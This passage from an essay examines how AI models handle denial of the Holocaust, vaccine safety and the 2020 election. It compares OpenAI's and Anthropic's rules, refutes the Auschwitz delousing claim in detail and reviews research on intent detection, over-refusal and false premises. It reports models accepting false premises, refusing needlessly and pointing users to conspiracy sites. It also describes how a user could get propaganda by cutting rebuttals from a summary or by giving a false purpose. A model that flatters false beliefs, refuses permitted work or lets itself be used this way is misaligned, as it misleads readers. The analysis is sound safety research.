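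OpenAI adopted part of this argument when it revised its Model Spec on 12 February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to "intellectual freedom", meaning that people should be able to explore, debate and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions. Under the revised spec, no idea is "inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. The model must still refuse to give instructions for building a bomb, and it should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda.

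This is far from a promise to write whatever a user wants. The principle about ideas covers discussion, and the exception for harm allows a refusal to write a leaflet. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (July 2025) adds that on topics with competing political or ideological viewpoints, the aim is to explore several perspectives rather than give a single answer. Applying that aim to the outcome of the 2020 election would create the same problem as C-SPAN's search for an opposing view.

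The February statement had a mixed reception. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz called the emphasis on users' intellectual freedom "pretty great", but he was less happy with the instruction that a model should refuse requests only when its chain of command, which ranks whose instructions take priority, requires it. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* was more sceptical. It argued that choosing which context to include in an answer is an editorial decision, however neutral the company tries to be, and noted that people who had accused OpenAI of political bias had recently gained the power to punish it. OpenAI has said politics played no part in the changes.

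### The argument that denial is already online

Defenders of writing on request also argue that refusal prevents very little. Denialist books and videos have been online for decades, and a search will find the disinfection claim already written up. If one company's model won't write the leaflet, another's may. People can also download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't supervise them. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz thought such models had already overtaken most of the Model Spec. If so, a refusal mostly inconveniences the teacher, because the propagandist will get the leaflet elsewhere.

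If denialist text is available everywhere, no company controls what people can argue, so this argument conflicts with the worry about powerful companies. The two are compatible only if refusals discourage casual users much more than determined ones. That is plausible, but it also gives a reason to refuse, since some people who ask for a denialist leaflet are casual users who would give up.

The main answer to the "already online" argument is that a model can write new material, including whatever a particular campaign lacks. Many old denialist texts are long, dated and clumsy, and a model can restate their claims in clear modern prose. It can write a hundred versions in different voices, so that one person's campaign looks like many people's opinion. Fresh wording can also get past filters that look for copies of known texts. A model can tailor a vaccine claim to new mothers or to soldiers,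 and it can translate denialist claims into languages in which few historians or doctors have published rebuttals.

Defenders of the permissive view can reply that writing was rarely the main difficulty in spreading denial. Someone with a hundred posts still needs accounts to publish them and people to read them, and platforms can act against fake accounts whoever wrote the text. Grok's comment spread because it appeared on X, and its wording mattered little. People who rebut denial can use the same fluency and translation. A doctor who speaks no Romanian can now answer a Romanian rumour the day it appears, but many people who saw the rumour won't look for the answer, so it still has to reach them.

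Mowshowitz thought that people had greatly exaggerated how close open models were to closed ones. He also said that a company should want its own model to avoid causing harm whatever others release, which is another reason for it to keep its rules. For the same reason, a printer can turn down the Auschwitz leaflet even knowing that a shop across town will print it.

A model mainly adds the ability to produce text at scale, so a company might have it write one leaflet for anyone who asks but refuse to write a hundred posts. The company would then have to detect when a user requests the hundred posts one at a time.

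## The case for answering questions and declining propaganda

Some people think a model should refuse to write even one denialist leaflet but should answer almost any question about the leaflet's claims. They accept that both requests draw on much the same knowledge, but the results reach different readers. Someone who asked a question can object to the answer or check it before repeating it. The leaflet goes to strangers who didn't ask anything and can't tell from reading it what the writer left out.

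Writing for strangers can't be wrong in itself, because campaign speeches, advertisements and newspaper columns are for strangers too. Someone who hears a speech for one candidate will probably hear from the other, and can weigh both against their own values. But to recognise that the Auschwitz leaflet is false, a reader needs particular facts that it leaves out, such as what the SS wrote about heating a cellar in March 1943. The case for declining therefore also depends on the claim being false beyond reasonable dispute and on the text presenting it as true, so it is narrower than a case against all propaganda. A column against compulsory vaccination would be acceptable if it argued about what governments may demand of people, but not if it relied on the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

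An answer can also reach people outside the conversation, as Grok's comment on X did, so a model that replies in public has to be especially careful to get the facts right.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's earliest published rules leaned towards leaving users' beliefs alone. The first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), from May of that year, included a rule headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which asked models to inform users without influencing them. In its example, a user insists that the Earth is flat after the model has said otherwise. OpenAI preferred a reply saying that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model wasn't there to persuade anyone. It rated a reply that went on to give the evidence as worse.

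A model that followed this example on Auschwitz would state the facts once and then back off when the user brought up ventilation. That might be sensible with a convinced denier who wants a quarrel, but it would fail a teenager who has seen a video about the ventilation and wants to know what is wrong with it. OpenAI did guard against false balance in the draft by asking models to explain how much support each view has and to give it attention accordingly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* thought that institutions vaguely present both sides to avoid looking biased, and wanted models to separate factual claims from value judgements instead. This distinction is useful here because whether the SS gassed people in a particular cellar doesn't depend on anyone's values.

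OpenAI later replaced the heading. The *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025 says the model must not pursue an agenda of its own, and counts refusing to engage with a controversial topic as one way of doing so. It now uses whether the Earth is flat as an example of a factual question, which the model should answer from the best-supported evidence. Where there is no valid opposing perspective, the model should answer plainly "without resorting to false neutrality". The model still shouldn't try to persuade people who haven't asked for that, but it should give arguments to a user who says "Change my mind".

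These rules serve the doubter fairly well. OpenAI has since revised them. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an update of 18 August 2026 that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which make a question loaded.

It is harder to tell how OpenAI's guidelines apply to the leaflet. OpenAI wants models to fulfil most requests to argue from any point on a spectrum of opinion. For example, a model should write an argument that Stalin was a good leader, while acknowledging that his regime killed millions. But it should decline to write a pamphlet convincing young people to join the terrorist group ISIS, even with a disclaimer, and offer to explain how such pamphlets work.

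Like the essay on Stalin, the Auschwitz leaflet defends a regime that no longer exists, and it needn't recruit anyone. But it is ready to hand out, as the pamphlet is, and it can't include the acknowledgement that makes the Stalin essay tolerable, because its purpose is to deny the killing.

Under OpenAI's rules, much depends on whether the leaflet counts as hateful. The ban on hateful content is at the highest level, where neither a user nor an operator can override it, while the rule about presenting any perspective is only a default. The ban covers language that demeans or dehumanises a protected group, but allows critical or educational uses that don't endorse or legitimise such language. Neither the rule nor its examples mention denial. Including denial is reasonable, since a leaflet saying that the SS only disinfected clothes implies that Jewish survivors made up the murder of their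 families. But a leaflet entirely about pipes and cyanide might not contain a single insult, and a model that checked only for insults would miss it.

Vaccine and election claims usually fall outside that ban. OpenAI has another high-level rule against manipulating the political views of specific people or demographic groups, but it allows political content for a broad audience. Under that rule, a model should refuse to write a letter that plays on elderly voters' fears about stolen ballots, but it could write a general essay arguing that Trump won in 2020. OpenAI's usage policies separately prohibit political messaging at scale.

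A rule about honesty doesn't necessarily protect the leaflet's readers. By default, OpenAI doesn't want its models to mislead users or third parties, but users can override this default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity yield to explicit instructions so that any change of factual stance is visible. The change is visible to the user who orders the leaflet, but not to someone who finds it in a letterbox and never saw the instruction.

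OpenAI's rules on illegal activity come closest to the principle behind answering questions but declining propaganda. Under these rules, a model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who is merely curious, but not for someone who says they are building one and wants to buy enough explosive, even though the formula is the same and anyone can look it up. OpenAI's reason is that helping the second person would implicitly endorse the illegal plan. The comparison applies most directly in Germany, where producing denialist material for distribution can itself be a crime. Elsewhere, a model would have to rely on the rule against hateful content or on its own judgement. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the written rules are only a guide to what ChatGPT will do.

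### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a short list of absolute prohibitions, which includes help with biological weapons but not denialist writing. For most other requests, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the benefits of helping, and to consider how much its help adds to what people can already find. Access to information and creative freedom count in favour of helping.

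The constitution is much clearer about questions. Anthropic wants Claude to be reticent about its opinions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. Anthropic, too, uses the shape of the Earth as an example. Honesty doesn't settle whether Claude should write the leaflet, however, because Anthropic doesn't treat a persuasive essay that a user has requested as Claude's own assertion. Neither company has an honesty rule that would stop the leaflet, so the decision depends on the harm it might do.

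In November 2025, Anthropic published a statement on political even-handedness that says Claude should give the best case for "most viewpoints" when asked, and represent several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. There is a consensus about Auschwitz, so Claude shouldn't answer a question about the gas chambers by giving two sides equal weight. It is less clear whether Claude should write the deniers' best case on request, because "most" implies exceptions and Anthropic didn't list them.

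The system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 the same month seems to make the exceptions very narrow. It tells Claude to treat a request to argue for a position, including a factual one, as a request for the case its defenders would make, and to end with opposing views or factual objections. Claude shouldn't decline because of possible harm unless the position is very extreme, such as support for endangering children or for targeted political violence. If Holocaust denial isn't that extreme, Claude would write the case and add a rebuttal at the end, where a leaflet writer could most easily cut it. OpenAI's treatment of the ISIS pamphlet is sounder on this point.

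Anthropic writes a new system prompt for each model, and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) covers only the Claude website and phone apps. Businesses that build their own products on Claude supply their own instructions. Anthropic's usage policy applies more widely and is stricter. It prohibits customers from using Claude to promote hatred of a group, give false or misleading information about medicine and science, or create conspiracy narratives that target particular people. The vaccine leaflet clearly breaks this policy, and the Auschwitz leaflet almost certainly does. But the policy covers what customers may do, and a model still has to decide what to write when a customer ignores it.

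### Answering the question about ventilation

Suppose a user asks whether the ventilation and the Zyklon B at Auschwitz point to delousing. The model should first answer no, then explain what is true in the claim. Typhus, which lice spread, was a serious problem in the camp. The SS fumigated clothing and barracks with Zyklon B, pellets that give off hydrogen cyanide, and probably most of the Zyklon B delivered to Auschwitz was used for this. An underground morgue also needs ventilation. The poison and the fans would not prove murder on their own, so the answer has to rest on what the SS built and what people who were there described.

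The largest gas chambers were in Crematoria II and III at Birkenau, the biggest part of the Auschwitz complex. Each building had furnaces at ground level and two large cellars. The architects originally designed both cellars as morgues, and the ventilation dates from that design. In late 1942 the camp's construction office began to change the plans. It removed a chute for sliding corpses into the basement and kept a staircase, which living people could walk down. It also changed the doors of one cellar to open outwards; bodies piled against doors that opened inwards would have held them shut.

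The office's correspondence from early 1943 explains the changes. Besides the January letter that calls this room a "gassing cellar", three records are particularly relevant:

- On 26 February the office asked Topf and Sons, the firm that supplied the furnaces, for ten gas detectors for the crematorium. Topf replied on 2 March that it was looking for devices that could show traces of hydrogen cyanide.
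- On 6 March the office agreed to a plan for preheating the cellar. People keep morgues cool, but hydrogen cyanide boils at about 26 degrees Celsius, so it spreads faster from the pellets in a warm room. The SS soon dropped the plan for technical reasons.
- On 31 March the office ordered a gas-tight door for the equivalent cellar in Crematorium III, with a peephole of double glass, and specified that it should match the door already made for Crematorium II.

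In his time sheets, Topf's fitter, Heinrich Messing, called the other cellar an undressing cellar and recorded that he had started the gas chamber's ventilation on 13 March. That night the SS murdered nearly 1,500 Jews from the Kraków ghetto there. The ventilation cleared the poison so that prisoners could go in and remove the bodies. Crematoria IV and V, whose gas chambers were above ground, had no mechanical ventilation at first, so the SS aired them by opening the doors.

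The user might correctly object that delousing rooms sometimes had gas-tight doors with peepholes too, and a model should say that this is true. A peephole alone proves little, but the delousing explanation also has to account for the undressing room, the heating plan and the furnaces upstairs, in a camp that had separate buildings for delousing. Deniers have at various times called the cellar a morgue, a delousing room and an air-raid shelter, but each suggestion explains only a few of the documents.

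Members of the SS described the killing themselves. Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, did so at Nuremberg in 1946 and at greater length in a Polish prison before his execution. Deniers point out, correctly, that British soldiers beat him after his arrest, and some of his figures for the number of victims were far too high, so a model shouldn't rest the case on his first confession. The evidence from Johann Paul Kremer, an SS doctor, is harder to dismiss because he kept a private diary at the camp. In September 1942 he wrote that Dante's *Inferno* seemed almost a comedy compared with a "special action" he had attended, and he later told a Polish court that this had been a gassing. It took place in one of two converted farmhouses that the SS used before it finished the large crematoria. Hans Stark, who stood trial in Frankfurt in the 1960s with other former camp staff, admitted that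 he had once poured Zyklon B into a gas chamber himself.

The SS forced a group of mostly Jewish prisoners, the Sonderkommando, to empty the gas chambers and burn the bodies. One of them, Henryk Tauber, gave Polish investigators a long statement in May 1945 describing the undressing room, the ventilation and the wire-mesh columns through which the SS lowered the pellets. An SS inventory of the building lists four wire-mesh insertion devices and four wooden covers, although a clerk seems to have entered them against the wrong cellar. Others in the group wrote accounts during the war and buried them near the crematoria, where they were found after liberation.

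Chemical tests come last because they prove the least, though deniers often begin with them. In 1988 Fred Leuchter, an American who sold execution equipment to prisons, travelled to Poland on behalf of Ernst Zündel, a denier on trial in Toronto. Leuchter chipped about thirty pieces of masonry from Auschwitz and Birkenau without permission and had a laboratory in Massachusetts analyse them. The sample from a delousing room contained more than 1,000 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, while those from the gas chambers contained at most eight, and often no detectable cyanide. Leuchter wrongly concluded that no one could have used the gas chambers for executions.

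Leuchter's reasoning had two serious flaws. First, he assumed that killing people takes at least as much gas as killing lice, but about 300 parts per million of hydrogen cyanide in the air, a small fraction of what fumigators used, is enough to kill a person. Second, his sampling was poor. Cyanide hardly penetrates brick and mortar, and James Roth, the chemist who ran the laboratory's tests, later put the depth at about ten micrometres. Leuchter had delivered thick lumps without saying where they came from, so the laboratory ground them up whole and diluted whatever was on the surface. The samples also differed in their exposure to the weather, because the SS blew up Crematoria II and III in January 1945 and the ruins had been in the open for 43 years, while the delousing buildings were still standing.

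Jan Markiewicz and colleagues at the Institute of Forensic Research in Kraków published a more careful study in 1994. They found cyanide compounds in the ruins of the gas chambers and in the delousing rooms, but none in prisoners' living quarters, which the SS had fumigated at most a few times. They left out Prussian blue, a stable pigment that stains the walls of the delousing rooms, because they weren't sure how it had formed there. Deniers criticise this choice, and chemists still can't fully explain why the pigment forms in some conditions and not in others. The study shows that the gas chambers' walls were exposed to cyanide, but it can't show how often, which historians establish from documents and witnesses.

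Robert Jan van Pelt, a historian of architecture, set out most of this evidence for Deborah Lipstadt's defence against David Irving. Irving, who had published Leuchter's report in Britain, accepted in court that it contained serious errors. The judge found that no objective, fair-minded historian would have serious cause to doubt that there were gas chambers at Auschwitz and that the SS used them to kill Jews on a substantial scale. A model could point the user to the judgment and van Pelt's report, which are both public, so that the user can check these claims independently.

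Few users will want all of it at once. Someone who has seen a short video may need only the point about lice, the detectors and the heating plan, and can ask for more.

### Declining a leaflet about the same claim

If the user wants a leaflet arguing that the gas chambers were for delousing, the model would draw on the same evidence but write a much shorter response. It would decline, explaining that the claim is false and that readers would have no way of learning what the leaflet leaves out. It might mention the order for cyanide detectors as evidence against the claim, in case the user believes it, and offer to write a leaflet that explains the claim and answers it. It wouldn't need to accuse the user of antisemitism or recite the whole history of Crematorium II, which the user hadn't asked for.

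A model that only avoided false sentences could still write a denialist leaflet. The SS used Zyklon B on clothing, architects labelled the gas chamber cellar a morgue, and the walls of the delousing rooms contain more cyanide than those of the gas chambers. An honest answer would include all three facts and explain why they don't support denial. A leaflet that left out the explanation would lead most people to a false conclusion. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering, and checking each line of the leaflet for accuracy wouldn't detect it.

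The same approach works for the other subjects. If a parent asks about deaths in the federal database of vaccine reports, the answer should explain that most of them are coincidental. A leaflet that gave the number of reported deaths without this explanation would be accurate but would still frighten people into a bad decision. If a user asks about the 2020 election, a model could describe the mistakes officials made, since the user may have heard of them, and explain that recounts and audits found nothing that would have changed the result. It would decline to write a post that listed the mistakes and implied that Trump had won.

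A denialist text has to leave out nearly all the evidence to persuade, whereas an honest case for a candidate or a tax usually remains convincing after the other side replies. Defenders of writing on request could object that almost every persuasive text leaves things out, including the speech that OpenAI allows a model to write for a candidate. The difference is one of degree, and models will sometimes misjudge it. Restricting refusals to claims as thoroughly settled as the three in these examples reduces mistakes, but it also allows a good deal of misleading text on less settled matters.

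### When someone copies out the summary

The hardest objection to answering questions and declining propaganda is that the distinction seems to hinder only people who can't edit a model's answer. A propagandist who is refused a denialist leaflet can ask for a summary of what deniers argue. If the model answers well, the summary will be clear, accurate and well organised. He can then delete the rebuttals and print the rest, which gives him most of what he wanted.

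OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in its first draft. A model that won't give tips on shoplifting may still advise a shopkeeper on how to prevent it, and a thief could use that advice. Most people wouldn't want to deny shopkeepers the advice for that reason. The comparison is imperfect, since a thief needs only the information, while a propagandist also needs persuasive wording. A summary written for someone who wants to understand denial gives the propagandist less of that wording.

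The way a model structures its answer can make denialist arguments harder to copy. If it lists five arguments and then five replies, a user can copy the arguments and leave out the replies. If it explains each claim through its error, for example by saying that Leuchter found little cyanide because the laboratory had ground up the whole brick, there is no separate argument to copy. This also helps honest readers, who don't have to look further down for the reply to each claim. A determined user could still rewrite such an account as propaganda in an hour at most.

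A user could turn a model's summary of denial claims into propaganda in seconds by pasting it back in and asking the model to remove the rebuttals. OpenAI makes an exception under which a model may translate, shorten or correct certain kinds of restricted or sensitive text that the user supplies, as long as it adds nothing harmful. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so changing it adds little risk. That reasoning holds for correcting spelling but not for removing the rebuttals, which turns an account of denial into an argument for it without adding a word. Translation is also doubtful, since a Romanian version of a denialist leaflet can reach people who couldn't have read the original. A model that declines to write such a leaflet should also decline to produce one by deletion, whatever the exception allows for other texts.

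The availability of deniers' arguments online isn't enough to justify summarizing them while refusing to write a denialist leaflet, since it would excuse the leaflet too. Anyone who draws that line has to believe that the finished leaflet adds something the bare arguments lack, such as a tone that suits its audience. This claim about persuasion is plausible, but it needs evidence.

Refusing to write the summary as well would fail the history teacher and the daughter preparing to talk to her father. Writing a weak summary wouldn't solve the problem because, as Mill would have pointed out, a summary too weak for a propagandist to use would also be too weak to teach from.

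A model is also less responsible for a denialist leaflet if a user made it by cutting the rebuttals from the model's summary than if the model wrote it on request. In its constitution, Anthropic treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that comes about through someone else's free choice. The user who cuts the rebuttals has at least seen them and has decided that other people shouldn't. This difference matters when judging the model's conduct, but it doesn't help anyone the leaflet deceives. It reduces the amount of denial in circulation only to the extent that having to edit the summary deters people, as it probably does with some casual users.

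A model can be helpful while limiting how much denialist material it supplies. A user who asks about ventilation needs an answer about ventilation, not a catalogue of denialist claims. A user who asks for the deniers' arguments in their own voice, with no commentary, is in effect requesting propaganda. The model can check whether the text would still argue for the claim if someone printed it on its own. That test allows a summary with rebuttals and an uncle's speech in a novel where his family answers back, but it excludes the standalone posts that moderators need.

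## Can a model tell a doubter from a propagandist?

In text-based judgment, a model checks only whether a text would still argue for a denial claim if someone printed it. In intent-based judgment, it tries to infer from the wording, the stated purpose and the rest of the conversation whether the user wants to learn or to deceive. The two methods usually lead to the same decision about a request for a leaflet claiming that the Auschwitz gas chambers were for delousing, but to different ones when a denier asks a polite question or a museum curator needs a mock leaflet for a display.

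When a model is asked a question, it can judge the text it would write, so it mostly doesn't need to guess the asker's motives. Suppose a doubter and a committed denier both ask what is wrong with the delousing explanation. The best reply to both covers the SS's order for gas detectors, the plan to heat the cellar and the testimony of the Sonderkommando. This answers the doubter's question and is of little use to the denier, since nearly every line counts against his claim. He might learn which documents he will have to explain away, but Robert Jan van Pelt's report already lists them.

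Anyone judging a reply by its text has to account for how people copy it. A reply pasted into a post loses the question that prompted it, any caveats from earlier in the conversation, and any disclaimer the user cuts off.

### A base-rate example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who ask a question that sounds like denial, 50 are propagandists and 950 are sincere. A detector that is right 90% of the time about each group flags 45 of the propagandists and 95 of the sincere askers, so 68% of the 140 people it flags are sincere.

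The detector does badly because sincere askers outnumber propagandists by 19 to 1. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a propagandist by nine (90% divided by 10%), raising them from 1:19 to 9:19. For a flag to be right more often than wrong, the detector would need to be more than 95% accurate on both groups.

Refusing everyone the detector flags would do more harm than good, because 95 people with a real question would get no answer, while the 45 flagged propagandists would lose only a rebuttal they didn't want. The detector would also miss five other propagandists.

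The same detector's flags are right much more often when people ask for a finished leaflet. If 500 of 1,000 such people are propagandists, it flags 450 of them and 50 others, so only 10% of those flagged are sincere. The detector is no more accurate than before, but propagandists make up a larger share of the people asking. Text-based judgment would decline all 1,000 leaflets, including those for the 450 sincere people whom the detector would have let through. This is its main drawback, and offering a leaflet that answers the claim makes up for only part of it.

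### What people say they want

The signals available to a model are weak, so a detector that is right 90% of the time would be impressive. The easiest signal to spot is the verb, since "explain" usually introduces a question and "write" a request for text. But a user can ask a model to explain, as a convinced sceptic would, why the gas chambers were for delousing, and receive what is effectively a denialist leaflet. A pupil may also use "write" when asking for help with an essay on Fred Leuchter's sampling errors.

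Models also seem to respond less safely when asked for explanations. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. A model counted as safe on a set only if all three replies were safe. Models met this standard less often when the task was to explain something than when it was to give a plan or procedure. The subjects included weapons, poisons and hacking, but not misinformation. An explanation of how a poison works can be dangerous on its own, whereas an explanation of a denial claim normally includes the reasons it is false. Even so, if a model applied weaker safeguards whenever a request included the word "explain", a propagandist could easily get around them by using that word.

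Users often say who a text is for or why they want it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) gives the example of a camper and someone who plans to burn evidence of a crime, who both ask the same question about making fire without matches. A model can distinguish them only by what else they choose to say.

Such additions make a large difference. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) took 398 queries that look harmful and gave each an innocent purpose. In one, a user taking a marketing course asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media. They listed the information each innocent user would need, about 18 items on average, and measured how much of it 14 models supplied. The models supplied 10.5% to 37.6% of the items when given only the query, and 25.1% to 72.1% when the same message also stated the purpose.

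The models evidently had the information and gave more of it to users with a good reason. A propagandist can easily claim to be taking a course, but the results don't show how models deal with liars, because every stated purpose in the experiment was true by design.

Someone who wants propaganda has more to lose by lying about the audience, because the text has to suit its readers. A user who wants a vaccine leaflet for new mothers must say so or settle for a worse leaflet. So a user's description of the audience is better evidence of who will read the text than of the user's motives. If the text is for a parents' group, parents will read it, whatever the user hopes they will conclude.

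A model can also ask a clarifying question, which the grading instructions in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) treat as an appropriate reply to an ambiguous request. Asking where the text will appear is probably better than asking why the user wants it, because honest users can answer without defending their character and the answer helps the model decide what to write.

A demand to leave out all rebuttals is more informative than the request's verb or stated purpose. Someone trying to find out whether a claim is true has little reason to forbid the model from saying it's false. But a debater with only two minutes to argue one side might make the same demand, as might a teacher who plans to hand out the rebuttal in the next lesson. A careful propagandist won't make it and will delete the rebuttals himself. The demand matters mainly because the resulting text will contain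 no rebuttals, whoever asked for it.

### Loaded and leading questions

A false premise in a question isn't reliable evidence of bad faith. People who have just watched a denialist video tend to repeat its assumptions because they don't know any others. A parent who asks why doctors hid the link between vaccines and autism may be frightened rather than hostile. Whatever the parent's motive, the model needs to correct the false premise, and experiments suggest that models often don't.

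Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested this with the policies of German political parties. They wrote 882 questions containing a false premise, based on 38 claims on which the parties had declared their positions before the 2024 European elections. One question was whether voters resented that the far-right AfD did not favour permanent border controls, when in fact it did. They put each question to three models three times and had people classify the answers. To test the models' knowledge, they also asked directly whether each party held the position.

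OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly. But when a question contained a false premise, it accepted the premise in 41.4% of its answers and rejected it in 38.1%. The rest were too vague to classify. A smaller model from Mistral accepted the premise in 64.1% of its answers. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, because even when all six of GPT-4o's direct answers about a claim were correct, it rejected the false premise all three times for only about 53% of the loaded questions.

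GPT-4o also did better on direct questions whose correct answer was yes (89.5% right) than on those whose correct answer was no (63.6%). Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this with the human habit of avoiding open disagreement to spare someone embarrassment. That habit may be harmless in social conversation, but a model that shares it would accept the frightened parent's false premise that doctors hid the link. A companion study, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), used premises so blatantly false that the researchers expected any person to object.

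Chatbots did better with famous conspiracy theories. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) describe asking seven chatbots between five and 15 questions about each of nine theories in late 2024, in the voice of a "casually curious" user. Five theories were old, including the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, and four came from recent news, such as the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton. Some questions were neutral ("What are chemtrails?") and others were leading ("Why are chemtrails so harmful?").

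The chatbots countered the theory with facts in 78% of their replies to leading questions and 73% of their replies to neutral ones. They were non-committal in 14% and 18%, respectively. The researchers didn't consider these differences substantial, but the results are mildly encouraging because the chatbots didn't refuse to engage with people who asked leading questions, and were no more likely to agree with them than with people who asked neutral ones.

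The two studies' results probably differ because the models' training data contained more rebuttals of some false claims than of others. Many online articles explain that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, but few rebut the claim that the AfD opposes border controls. If this is right, a model will usually correct a user who assumes that vaccines cause autism, but may accept a false detail about a particular vaccine ingredient or a particular county's ballots. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, and FitzGerald and colleagues included no questions about the Holocaust or vaccines.

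The answers varied much more between chatbots than between the two kinds of question. Google's Gemini answered 36 of the questions with a stock reply that it couldn't help. Grok's "Fun Mode" directed the curious user to websites that promote September 11 conspiracy theories. The search-based chatbot Perplexity was the most consistent at correcting false claims and pointing to reliable sources. The answers also varied by topic. Nearly all the chatbots firmly rejected conspiracy theories about Obama's birthplace, but they were much more willing to entertain theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

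FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies add safeguards one topic at a time. They would prefer models to recognise conspiracist ways of asking on any topic and respond firmly. This is good advice if a model that recognises a leading question corrects its premise without becoming suspicious of the person asking. The researchers also warn that bluntly shutting down curious users may send them to sources that welcome their curiosity.

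### How users respond to evidence

A longer conversation offers better evidence, though not proof. A doubter who hears about the gas detectors might ask what the supplier wrote back, while a propagandist is more likely to ignore the answer and make another claim. But a sincere person who has just watched an hour of denialist video may also raise its claims one after another without conceding any. People often change their minds later, if at all, and a clever propagandist can thank the model for its help in order to seem sincere.

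Zheng and colleagues also simulated 5,970 conversations in which the user replied to the model's first answer. In some, the user clarified the innocent purpose. In others, the user only complained, reworded the request or said something like "I see". By the end of the conversation, the models had supplied 37.0% to 75.2% of the information the user needed if the user had clarified, and 15.3% to 49.6% if not. This is roughly how a model should behave, since a complaint gives it no new reason to help.

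The extra help came with more harmful replies. The researchers scored harmfulness from one to five and took the worst reply in each conversation. With clarifications, the average worst score was higher than the average for first replies by 0.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.4 points for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They also found that refusing outright at the start gave no lasting safety advantage. This suggests that a stern first reply to a question about denial does little to stop propagandists, because the model may still write denialist content five messages later.

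### The operator's context

The operator's system prompt is harder for a user to fake than a stated purpose. If a Holocaust museum tells its chatbot that visitors will ask about denial claims, the chatbot can reasonably assume that most who ask are sincere. In the invented example, if only five of the museum's 1,000 askers were propagandists, about 96% of the people the same detector flagged would be sincere, so the museum would have even less use for it.

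A general-purpose assistant's system prompt usually doesn't describe the user, who could be a pupil or a campaigner. Even on a museum's website, a visitor can ask the assistant to write a denialist leaflet, and the museum's good purpose doesn't make the leaflet any better. Sometimes the operator is the propagandist and writes a system prompt that presents denial as balanced education. A model can give some weight to what an operator says about its users, but it still has to consider what it is writing for them.

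### Training models to judge their own output

OpenAI has moved some way from judging the user's intent to judging the text its models write. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how o3, which was trained to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent, responded to two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework material from a distance. The model answered one in full but refused the other, whose wording sounded slightly more sinister.

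Under the newer method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, a grader gives each reply a score between zero and one for safety and another for helpfulness. The reward is the two multiplied together:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose, again with invented scores, that a model writes an excellent denialist leaflet. The leaflet might score 0.9 for helpfulness, but if it scores 0 for safety, the reward is also 0. A curt refusal could score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. If the model declines, explains why the claim is false and offers a leaflet rebutting it, helpfulness and the reward might both reach 0.6. The model therefore learns to favor the most useful reply that is still safe. In a controlled comparison, this training made replies to ambiguous requests safer, while safety on plainly harmless and malicious requests stayed about the same.

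The researchers' safety score covers illegal activity, sexual content, hate speech and private data, so a grader might find nothing wrong with a polite leaflet saying that vaccines cause autism.

OpenAI still takes intent into account in one case. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. Questions about denial claims don't need the same rule, because an accurate account of Auschwitz doesn't help a denier deceive people the way accurate information about explosives can help a bomber. A model can tell even a self-declared propagandist how historians know that the SS gassed people at Auschwitz.

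Judging output is also hard in practice. Uppaal and colleagues gave models five wordings of each ambiguous request. On average, all five replies were safe for 53% of the requests and all five were unsafe for 21%. For the other 25%, safety changed with the wording, which is the problem OpenAI was trying to fix. Some models gave unsafe replies to requests they could identify as risky. When the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a request it had answered unsafely and asked how one should respond, it often recommended limiting the answer or refusing.

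Answering vaguely didn't keep the models' responses safe either. Uppaal and colleagues classed 58% of the general, high-level answers to ambiguous requests as unsafe, but only 19% of the answers in which the model had first turned the request into a safer task. The percentages are rough, because another model graded the answers and its scores differed from those of human raters by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from zero to three. If the pattern holds for denial, a vague paragraph about "questions some people have raised" is a worse response than a detailed leaflet that explains the claim and refutes it.

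### How closely models follow written rules

A developer might write a rule against persuasive denialist text and still find that its model breaks it. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow their developers' rules in general. They split three companies' published rules into separate statements and used a model to generate test prompts, keeping 20 per statement. They collected replies from 16 models and used models to judge whether the replies complied. Their main measure was whether a company's model follows the company's own rules when judged by that same model, which is about the most lenient judge available.

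Anthropic's models followed their company's rules in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. The researchers deliberately chose prompts that would produce both good and bad replies, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of ChatGPT's everyday answers break OpenAI's rules. Each company also had its own rules, so the figures can't show which company is strictest. Google's rules were for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot from 2022, and Anthropic's were from 2023, long before its current constitution.

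OpenAI's rule against political manipulation is the one closest to denialist writing, and GPT-4.1 did worse on it than on the company's rules overall. This is a reason for caution about election claims in particular. OpenAI's models did comparatively well on presenting a range of political opinions.

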